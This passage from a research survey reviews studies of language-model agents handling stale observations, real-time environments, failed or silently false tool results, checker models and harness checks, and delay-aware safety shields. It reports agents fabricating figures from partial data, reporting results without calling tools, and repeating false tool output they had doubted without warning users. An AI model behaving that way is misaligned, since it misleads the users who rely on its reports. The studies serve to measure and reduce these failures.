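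Coding agents also rely on instruction files that people write to describe a project, and many people never update them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports, for example, that after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still listed version 18 for 13 days. The paper also describes a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the instruction file specified one way of writing out messages and the existing code used another. The agent reported the conflict but followed the file. It followed the code only after the researchers added a sentence telling it to do so when the two conflicted.

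### Why agents rely on old information

An agent has to judge which information is likely to have changed, because rereading everything before each decision would be slow and mostly pointless. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this judgment with conversations in which a user asks a follow-up question after a short, medium or long gap. The topics ranged from archival records to stock prices. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer from its earlier result or call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

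The score averages two accuracy rates, one for cases that needed a new call and one for cases that didn't, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the models couldn't know how much time had passed, and they scored about 50%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Telling the models to consider elapsed time helped most of them only a little, while training them on such decisions looked more promising. Newer models may do better.

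An agent that takes a fresh reading may still use the old one if it stays in the context. In *When Context Changes* (2026), models read a text that changed a variable's value several times, and then had to state the current value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that variable. Larger models handled more revisions but still made errors after 64. They made none on texts of the same length without revisions, so length alone did not cause the errors.

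*STALE* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that stores an agent's memories. When someone asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when someone asked for neighbourhood resources as if the user still lived in Seattle, the system ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth. A Kalman filter avoids this problem because each new estimate replaces the last one.

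### Repairing the context

Liu and colleagues built a system called Concord that removes or corrects old values before the model sees them again. They borrowed the idea from computer processors, which keep local copies of data and must update or discard a copy when the original changes. Concord works in three steps:

1. *Registration.* When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the version of that source and the lines that the agent read.
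2. *Invalidation.* When the source changes, Concord finds every result that came from it and marks those that overlap with the changed lines as stale.
3. *Repair.* If the change is small, Concord corrects the old result in place. If it is large, Concord removes the result and tells the agent to read the source again.

The researchers tested it on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. Before each run, the test software replaced at least one necessary fact with a false one, such as a different year. As soon as the agent read the false version, the software restored the original. The agent's answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored file.

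| Treatment of the context | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct, GLM 5.2 | Correct, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens used, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Forced comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

Each model answered all 40 questions correctly when there were no false facts, so stale observations caused the errors.

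An alert helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it read a file after the alert, and in 6 of the other 22. In the forced comparison, the harness accepted no answer until the agent had used a tool that showed the old and new text together. This worked better but used about 70% more tokens than leaving the context unchanged, and GLM 5.2 still got nine answers wrong. One possible reason is that the context then contained both versions of the fact, and *When Context Changes* found that models return old values in that situation.

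Concord succeeded on all forty tasks, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. The test covered only local files, and Concord could detect every change because it monitored the tool that made them. If a person edited a file in another program, this version would miss the change. With a remote database, it might have to check for changes at intervals and could miss one that was undone between checks.

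Concord also doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn from a stale observation. If the shop agent had written in its plan that an order of 60 doesn't ship free, that line would remain after Concord corrected the threshold.

### When looking again helps and when it hurts

If a harness can't track changes at the source, it can still refresh by querying the environment again and adding the current observation to the context. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, found that refreshing often does harm beyond a small delay.

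Their agent used the model Qwen3-14B to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation. A quarter of the way through each run, the harness replaced a single observation with the one from one or two actions earlier, or with a message that the observation was unavailable. This did not change the simulated house. The table gives the results for 75 tasks. The selective refreshing column uses a rule described below.

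| Altered observation | Success, never refreshing | Success, refreshing selectively | Runs rescued | Runs ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0 | 0 |
| One action old | 68.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions old | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.0% | 73.3% | 1 | 0 |

One observation that was two actions old cut the agent's success rate by 21 percentage points. A missing observation lowered it less, probably because the agent received an explicit error message, whereas a stale observation looks normal.

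The researchers tested how refreshing affects individual runs on 106 tasks by copying each run at the same point and continuing it twice, once with a refresh and once without. The model always chose its most likely next token, so any difference came from the refresh. When the observation was two actions old, 17 runs succeeded only with the refresh and 10 succeeded only without it. When the observation had been correct all along, those counts were 2 and 6.

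Refreshing after a stale observation produced a net gain of 6.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 16.0), so the true average effect could be zero. The gain was 4.0 points on a second set of 100 tasks. Among 93 tasks that the agent could complete when nothing was altered, refreshing one action later gained more than refreshing immediately (11 versus 7).

To test whether correct information explained the rescues, the researchers made the same query but hid its result from the agent. They did this in 67 tasks, four actions after the stale observation. The full refresh gained a net nine tasks, and the refresh with hidden content gained a net seven. The hidden refresh also rescued eight of the ten runs that the full refresh rescued. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan, without any query, gained only one task.

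The new text was therefore unnecessary for most of the rescues. This is plausible because the harness had altered only one observation, and by then the agent had received correct ones after each of its later actions. The reason the query itself helped is less clear. The extra step may have interrupted an unproductive pattern of actions, but the experiment did not test that.

Since refreshing can ruin a run, Xiao and colleagues built a rule that decides when to do it. It looks at signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress, and estimates the probability of success without a refresh, $p_0$, and with one, $p_1$. It then computes

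$$(1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1)$$

The first term is large when the run will probably fail without a refresh and succeed with one. The second is large in the opposite case, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this possible harm. With the chosen value of 2, the result is positive only if refreshing would more than double the odds of success. For example, an agent with an even chance of success without a refresh would need a chance of more than two thirds with one. The rule also requires an estimated probability of at least 88% that the agent has received a faulty observation, and it allows only one refresh per run.

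Over all four conditions, the rule raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, a gain of 3.0 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 5.7). Most of the gain came from observations that were two actions old, for which success rose by 9.3 points (1.3 to 17.3). Even there, the rule recovered less than half of the success lost to stale observations. The rule never refreshed a correct observation.

A simpler rule refreshed whenever the agent seemed to have received a faulty observation. It refreshed about equally often and gained 2.0 points. The 1.0-point difference between the two rules has an interval from −0.7 to 2.7, so the experiment doesn't establish that predicting the outcome works better than detecting the fault. Three quarters of these test runs contained a fault, so the average gain would be much smaller in ordinary use, where faults are rarer.

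### The world moves while the model reasons

In ALFWorld, nothing happens until the agent acts, but many other environments keep changing while it decides. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures action age, the time from an observation to the moment the resulting action takes effect. In one of its examples, from the video game Snake, turning left is safe when the model reads the board. But the model takes 824 milliseconds to respond, and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. By the time the command takes effect, the snake has already moved down a square, and turning left takes it into a deadly object.

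Most tests of agents pause the environment while the model computes, which hides this problem. Some newer benchmarks let it keep running. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which messages arrive while the model writes. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a taxi, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks.

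If the model hasn't chosen an action when the environment advances, the software has to choose one for it, much as a controller must still issue a command when a reading is missing. *System1-Arena* (2026) continues the agent's previous action. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark based on multiplayer shooting games, uses a preset default action.

When the clock keeps running while a model reasons, the model's score depends on how fast the company's servers are. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the model's own behaviour by running 50 web tasks and games, such as bidding in an auction, with three clocks. The live clock counted the model's actual response time, the paused clock stopped while the model reasoned, and the token clock advanced one simulated second for every 64 tokens the model generated, regardless of server speed. With high reasoning effort, Claude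 Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the live clock. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 70%, 34% and 24%. Both models did much worse on the token clock than on the paused clock, so faster servers would recover only part of the loss.

The best success rate of any model on the live clock was 44%. In the games, people scored 72% and the best agent 32%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the agents. GPT-6 Astra completed 52% of the web tasks and people only 7%, perhaps because people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules.

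Some failures on the live clock had little to do with slow responses. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop customers from booking two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an update then reopened one. Six seconds later, the model received a screen showing the change. It waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving that cruise open for booking. The model behaved as though its earlier work still held, even though the current information was in its context.

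### Thinking longer or acting sooner

On the paused clock, more reasoning effort improved the results of all six models that Tang and colleagues compared, but its effect varied when time mattered. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 42% to 58% on the paused clock but lowered it from 16% to 8% on the live one. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's result from 44% to 30% and raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%.

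Pan and colleagues found a sharper reversal in the ranking of two models across six video games. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only chooses among given options, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol scored higher in five of the six. With the games running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Speed alone was not enough to score well, since all ten fast decision models averaged under a second per response and none scored above 17.

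An agent can also limit its reasoning time or plan several moves at once. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in three games that advanced after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that had to answer within each step scored 0.89 out of 1 on easy versions of the games and 0.15 on hard ones. An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out a plan scored 0.92 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when each step lasted 4,000, because the game had changed by the time the plan was ready.

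### Pairing a fast process with a slow one

Wen and colleagues' answer, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. The slow one reasons continuously about a snapshot of the game. Towards the end of each step, the fast one reads the current state and whatever the slow one has written so far, then chooses an action. The details in the slow model's reasoning may be out of date, but its long-term advice, such as that a route leads into a trap, often stays useful longer.

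This pair scored 0.50 on the hard games, compared with 0.15 for the fast agent, and 0.58 under the greatest time pressure, compared with 0.05 for the slow agent. It worked best when the fast model had just enough time to finish its answer. With less time, the fast model couldn't use the plan, and giving it more time meant starting it earlier, when the slow model had written less. The pair also won in a test that measured real time instead of counting tokens, but each step there lasted six minutes, far too slow for driving or most games.

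Pan and colleagues moved the slow process out of the game. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studies Jev's failures, tries other moves in paused copies of the game and writes instructions for Jev. Jev's response time therefore no longer depends on the slower model. New instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.5 to 24.2. After one round, Jev averaged 13.1 with instructions based only on recorded failures and 19.4 when both models also practiced. The method needs an environment that can be paused and reset, which the physical world can't be.

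Another way to save time is to fetch live data earlier. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Conditioning*, describe a Tencent agent that coaches players during a game. It requests the current game state as soon as it recognises what the player wants, while still speaking an opening phrase. An ordinary agent under time pressure may commit to an answer before that data has loaded. The Tencent agent's replies started after 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for an agent that planned first. The share of sessions in which every reply fitted the player's current situation rose from 26.5% to 46.5%. Adding checks against the player's inventory and earlier advice raised that share to 83.5%.

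### Training with the clock running

All these designs fix in advance how to divide time between thinking and acting. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, to set that division itself. They made three changes to ordinary training, in which the game waits for the model. First, they let the game run while the model reasoned. Second, they inserted each new observation into the context mid-reasoning, so that the model could revise its choice before acting. Third, they started with a slow game and gradually sped it up. The table shows the average score in Snake, out of 1, as they added each change.

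| Training | 200 tokens per game step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations during reasoning as well | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradual speed-up as well | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Fresh observations helped a lot at 200 tokens per step, but at higher speeds they hardly helped until the researchers also added the gradual speed-up.

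The next test was an unfamiliar task in Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, at 50 tokens per step. The model trained on a game that paused while it reasoned was hit by a car before it acted in every run. A model with a fixed limit on its reasoning always acted in time but made a fatal move in 76% of runs. The model with the full training won 69% of its runs, and it seems to have learned when further thought was worth the delay. With 400 tokens per step, however, the model with the fixed limit did slightly better, winning 97% of runs against 95%.

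On the unfamiliar tasks in both games, AgileThinker scored only 18% on average. But Schneider and colleagues built their version of it from the same small model, so this result doesn't show how well it would do with larger ones. Their own method has so far been tested only on simple two-dimensional games, and it requires control over the speed of the environment during training, which isn't possible for a robot learning to catch a falling ball.

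## Do language-model agents notice failed or false tool results?

The previous section covered tool results that went out of date after the agent read them. Tools can also fail outright or return false results from the start. In 2026, several research groups deliberately made tools fail or return false results. Agents usually noticed faults that came with an error message, but they noticed wrong values in the normal format far less often. Sometimes they questioned a value and reported it anyway.

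### With and without an error message

Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark, with tools for jobs such as booking travel and trading shares. The models completed 1,920 trials, each with one deliberate fault or none. Three of the four kinds of fault, such as a timeout, produced an error message. In the fourth kind, the test software silently altered the tool's result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read each tool result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

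Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked, so some of their reports in the silent-fault trials probably had nothing to do with the fault. Reporting rates for the three explicit faults differed by less than a percentage point, although each fault needed a different response.

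Silent faults seemed to do little damage to the outcome. The simulated environment ended up in the expected state 60.4% of the time after a silent fault, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. But this measure covers only what the agent changed, so it would not detect an error such as the agent reading a wrong price and passing it on to the user.

False results do much more damage when later steps depend on them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks that chain several tools together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked correctly, 49% when one call returned an error message, and 6% when one call returned a false result with no error message. Some of the false results should have looked suspicious, such as a negative stock count. In both cases, repeating the call would have fixed the problem.

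### Why partial data is worse than a refusal

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared agents' final answers with known correct ones. The agents used eight tools, including real files, databases and a local web server, in 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault. The researchers counted a run as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, about 19% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, and 25.9% for the smaller Llama model.

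The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| What the tool did | Correct answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Returned malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Demanded a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

In one example, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct figure was $48,750. A permission error also usually prevents a correct answer, but it gives the agent no data on which to base a false one. In 84 of the runs with partial data, the fault happened to leave the data unchanged, so the risk when data really is incomplete is probably higher than 38%.

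To test whether the returned content caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial, while the smaller Llama model's rate hardly changed (37% and 33%), so a clear denial helps some models much more than others.

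Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts a faulty result on first contact and builds an answer on it without retrying or flagging a problem. The alternative is that agents invent answers under pressure, after several failed retries. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because partial results never fail visibly, so every run with partial data falls into the low-retry group. When calls were denied outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries.

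The runs with partial or malformed data provide better evidence. In 91% of them the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. This fits the idea that reasoning lets an agent question a result before using it.

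*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about partial data. The researchers asked for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and every tool call returned something unusable. Their main analysis covers 688 questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model never gave a dishonest answer, meaning an unsupported value or a false excuse, when the tool returned an error message. It did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and only 3.5% of the time when the result was truncated.

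The two kinds of truncation were different, however. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, so there was nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues left half a table, which still adds up to a total. What seems to matter is whether something in the result can pass for an answer. (The figure of 45.3% may overstate the danger, since it counts replies that merely repeat the placeholder.)

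### Stating the right answer and giving the wrong one

Some agents question a false tool result and use it anyway, so unquestioning acceptance can't be the whole explanation for their errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced the relevant part of each result with something plausible but false, and measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer.

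| Tool | Agent adopted the false content | Same, where the model had been right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, especially for facts that change. Searching again would not have helped these agents, because the software inserted the same false answer each time. But several models answered "Albert II" after a false search result even though all 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. The errors on the code tasks are harder to justify, since each task was a single arithmetic operation that the models usually got right on their own.

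The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models adopted a wrong number, their reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning to the user. Yang and colleagues also presented the same wrong outputs to six models as information from the user. The models adopted them in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when the code tool returned them. Although the two set-ups also differed in other ways, the gap suggests that the models could recognise the errors but deferred to the tool.

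It is unclear whether reasoning helps agents handle faulty tool results. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning versions treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they were no better at recovering. Yet Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made both sizes of Qwen less likely to adopt plausible errors, and Kaynar and colleagues found that it reduced fabrication. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Kraishan's judge saw only what the agent wrote after the result, so a model that noticed the fault in its private reasoning but didn't mention it would count as not noticing. Much of the difference in Kraishan's comparison also came from a single family, Qwen.

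Too much distrust of tools also causes errors. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers from four models on four sets of mathematics problems. For every model on every set, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model followed its own reasoning instead of a correct tool result.

### Silent faults in real services

Ordinary web services produce silent faults even when researchers don't introduce them. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. On one people-search service, a search for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned zero results and no error. When the request gave the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit, so it had ignored the limit.

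Whether a service failed silently depended on how its documentation stated the rules. If the schema, the machine-readable description of the service, listed the allowed values or formats, all 111 wrong requests produced an error. If the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary tasks on such services. Where the description showed only a few examples of the accepted terms, the models used a wrong term on all 88 attempts. When the agents went on to write an answer, they detected the failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. After the researchers put the full list of terms in the schema, the error occurred in 0 of 89 attempts. (Several of them work for Monid, the company whose platform gave them access to the vendors.)

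A wrong request can also return accurate data about the wrong thing. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument in the agent's first call, for example from London to Manchester. In 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, this raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models judging the same answers found an increase of only 2.5 points. The panel had a description of each task but not the correct values, so it couldn't tell one city's temperature from another's. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore miss most of the errors that wrong requests cause.

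Gurram also found that agents reported results without running any tool, in up to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. This happened largely because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the harness accepted the answer and never made the call.

### Instructions in the prompt

Telling the agent to be careful is the cheapest remedy, and the results vary enormously:

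| Added instruction | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that each result is as expected (Kraishan, one model pair) | Silent faults noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrication, partial data | 38% | 40% |
| Verify conflicting results with more calls (Yang and colleagues) | False code results adopted | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| Warning that tools may fail (Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Tasks completed, one-time silent fault | 6.8% | 43.3% |
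| State first whether retrieval succeeded (Sethi and colleagues) | Dishonest answers | 14.1% | 0.9% |

Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from the kinds of faults they tested. Placeholders and negative stock counts look wrong to an agent that examines them, but half a table can look complete. An instruction not to invent anything has no effect when the agent hasn't noticed that anything is missing. The same instruction reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when the fault was a permission error.

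The effect of a warning also depends on the model. With the warning used by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved sixfold on one-time silent faults, but the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at 9%.

Sethi and colleagues instruct the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer. Instructions that only told the model to verify the result left 4.5% to 6.5% of answers dishonest. The researchers conclude that a prompt should name an acceptable alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined does this. Their instruction still helped when used with the prompts of three real frameworks, but 4% to 6% of answers remained dishonest. Every tool in their test failed, so the result doesn't show how often a model would write "FAILED" when the tool had returned a good value.

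### A second model that checks

Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agent and give it corrections. Their first version asked the monitor whether the final answer was fabricated. Of the monitor's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. In the final version, ordinary code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates simple totals. The monitor then checks only whether the agent has answered the right question. After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once.

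This raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The model intervenes only after an error message, and a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows that arrived. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but the share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

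A checker that sees only what the agent saw has little evidence that a result is false, as the first section noted about reviewers who read an agent's log. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested this by asking seven open models how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. Silent API faults, such as ignoring a condition, made the count wrong. Without protection, the models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault. With a judge model that saw only the ordinary results, the figure was 71.7% if the judge advised the agent and 70.8% if the harness blocked whatever the judge rejected.

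### Exact checks in the harness

More evidence has to come from more queries. Dip and colleagues use an invariant, a relation that must hold if the service works correctly. Let $N(A)$ be the number of records that meet condition $A$. For any second condition $B$,

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue has 120 blood samples, 30 of them from mice. A query for mouse samples should return 30 and a query for all other samples should return 90, for a total of 120. If the service ignores the species condition, it returns 120 for both queries. The counts then add up to 240, so the harness can detect the error without having the correct counts.

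Knowing this was not enough by itself. All the rows below except the first use this check:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% and 87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19% and 87% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% |
| Withheld the failed value | 1.7% | 0% and 4% |

In tests with an earlier version of the check, agents that got a warning still reported the suspect count in 64% of runs. Permission to abstain made a large difference, but only when combined with the evidence. With a general caution in the prompt, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. The result depended much less on the model when the harness withheld the suspect count and accepted only counts that had passed the check. Accuracy in runs without faults stayed at 84.9%.

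With the check, however, the agent rarely answers when there is a fault. Correct answers in those runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the method withholds bad values but doesn't find good ones. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, an agent without the check would answer 90% of all tasks, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong. With the check, it would answer 67%, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong.

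The check also misses any fault that leaves the results consistent with each other. If the catalogue also counted five rat samples as "mouse", it would return 35 and 85, which still add up to 120. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the method, the check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. A variant that repaired counts in a different way gave more correct answers on these faults, but it also marked 49 wrong answers as verified.

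The researchers found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services, with some counts up to 691 times too high. They then had agents query nine such services using documentation with one wrong filter name. Agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without protection and 21.3% with it. Rejecting any parameter missing from the service's published list worked just as well on these tasks, with wrong counts in 21.0% of runs. However, that check can't detect a mistyped value in a valid parameter, such as a bad date.

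### Learned checks and a way to recover

The results of many tools don't follow an exact relation that can be tested. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, instead learn rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive or a delivery date never precedes the order date. If a result breaks a rule, the harness leaves the result visible and adds a warning that lists other tools that could do the same job. On 80 difficult tasks from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the completion rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

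A warning that didn't list other tools left completion at the same level as no warning, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 points. More detail about the broken rule had no measurable effect. This helps explain why warnings failed in Dip and colleagues' catalogue, where an agent often had no better source and needed permission to give no answer.

How well learned checks work depends on which rules the software has learned. In the benchmark, the monitor detected 79.6% of silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.4% of normal results. It detected only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. Among these, it caught 83% of those that affected structured values such as numbers, but only 22% of those inside ordinary text. Similar learned rules were nearly useless for detecting Dip and colleagues' wrong counts, because a wrong count is still a positive whole number. They raised an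 alarm in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

Panthi and Abdelfattah compared 114 pairs of fault-free runs, with and without an advisory monitor. Any alarm in these runs was false, and the agent could ignore it. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. They calculate that, on the most pessimistic reading of their data, the monitor helps overall only if at least 32% of tasks contain a fault. On their central estimates, it does no net harm at any fault rate.

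A monitor that stops an agent after false alarms can do worse than stopping it at random. Gurram tested a monitor that made the agent abstain after a second tool error, or if its answer contained a number found in no tool result. Numbered lists and parts of dates also triggered the number rule. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor made the agent abstain on 186 tasks whose answers could be checked. The agent had got 100 of these wrong without the monitor, so abstaining avoided 100 wrong answers. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would be expected to avoid 130.

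Making every tool call twice and using the second result worked better than the more elaborate methods when faults soon cleared. With this approach, agents completed 60% of tasks that had a one-time silent fault, compared with 48% with Dip and colleagues' method. However, calling twice also repeats bookings and payments, and it doesn't help when the same fault recurs.

### Do newer models do better?

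Newer models still often accept false results. Besides their 14 main models, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on part of the search test. All four adopted plausible false answers about half the time. Even when they had given the right answer without searching, they adopted the false one in 33% to 40% of cases. In Dip and colleagues' catalogue, three versions of GPT-5.6 without protection gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of runs with a fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst.

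However, a warning cut Sol's wrong answers from 89% to 11%, while the seven open models barely changed. Another version, GPT-5.6 Luna, did slightly worse with a warning than without one. When told to run the consistency check themselves, the three models gave almost no wrong answers, but their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. When the harness ran the check and withheld values that failed it, the models were wrong in at most 1.4% of runs with a fault and right in 98% of runs without one. None of these studies tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

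## Can a safety monitor guarantee safety when its own view is delayed?

In the tests of language-model agents, a harness that withheld suspect values worked more reliably than a warning. A safety monitor can similarly block dangerous actions, but it also depends on observations.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If its monitor sees the road half a second late, the car covers another 5 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs 15. For a speed $v$, a braking rate $b$ and a delay $\tau$, the distance is

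$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

| Delay | Stopping distance at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed with 10 metres of clear road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 10 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 7.8 m/s |
| 1 second | 20 m | 6.2 m/s |
| 1.5 seconds | 25 m | 5.0 m/s |

Here the monitor can still guarantee safety despite the delay, but only for a smaller set of states (combinations of speed and clear distance).

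### Computing a shield as a game

A shield is a safety monitor that permits only actions from which safety can still be guaranteed under a given model. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, describe the usual way to compute one, as a game in which the environment tries to force the agent into an unsafe state. Without delay, the calculation goes as follows:

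1. List all states of the model and mark the unsafe ones, such as collisions.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe or removed state if the environment made the worst possible move.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions that cannot lead out of the remaining set.

A car 8 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s has not crashed yet, but the second step removes that state because no action can prevent the crash. The shield disables an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*).

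With a delay of $\delta$ steps, the shield has only the state from $\delta$ steps ago and the actions taken since. Delayed reinforcement learning uses the same augmented state, but the shield needs no probabilities. It computes every state the environment could have reached since then and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them.

The number of cases grows exponentially with the delay, as it does in reinforcement learning, so the algorithm that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use starts with no delay and adds one step at a time. For a delay of $d$, it permits an action only if the shield for a delay of $d-1$ would permit that action in every state the next reading could show. Before each increase in the delay, the algorithm discards the states that failed, because they would also fail at any longer delay.

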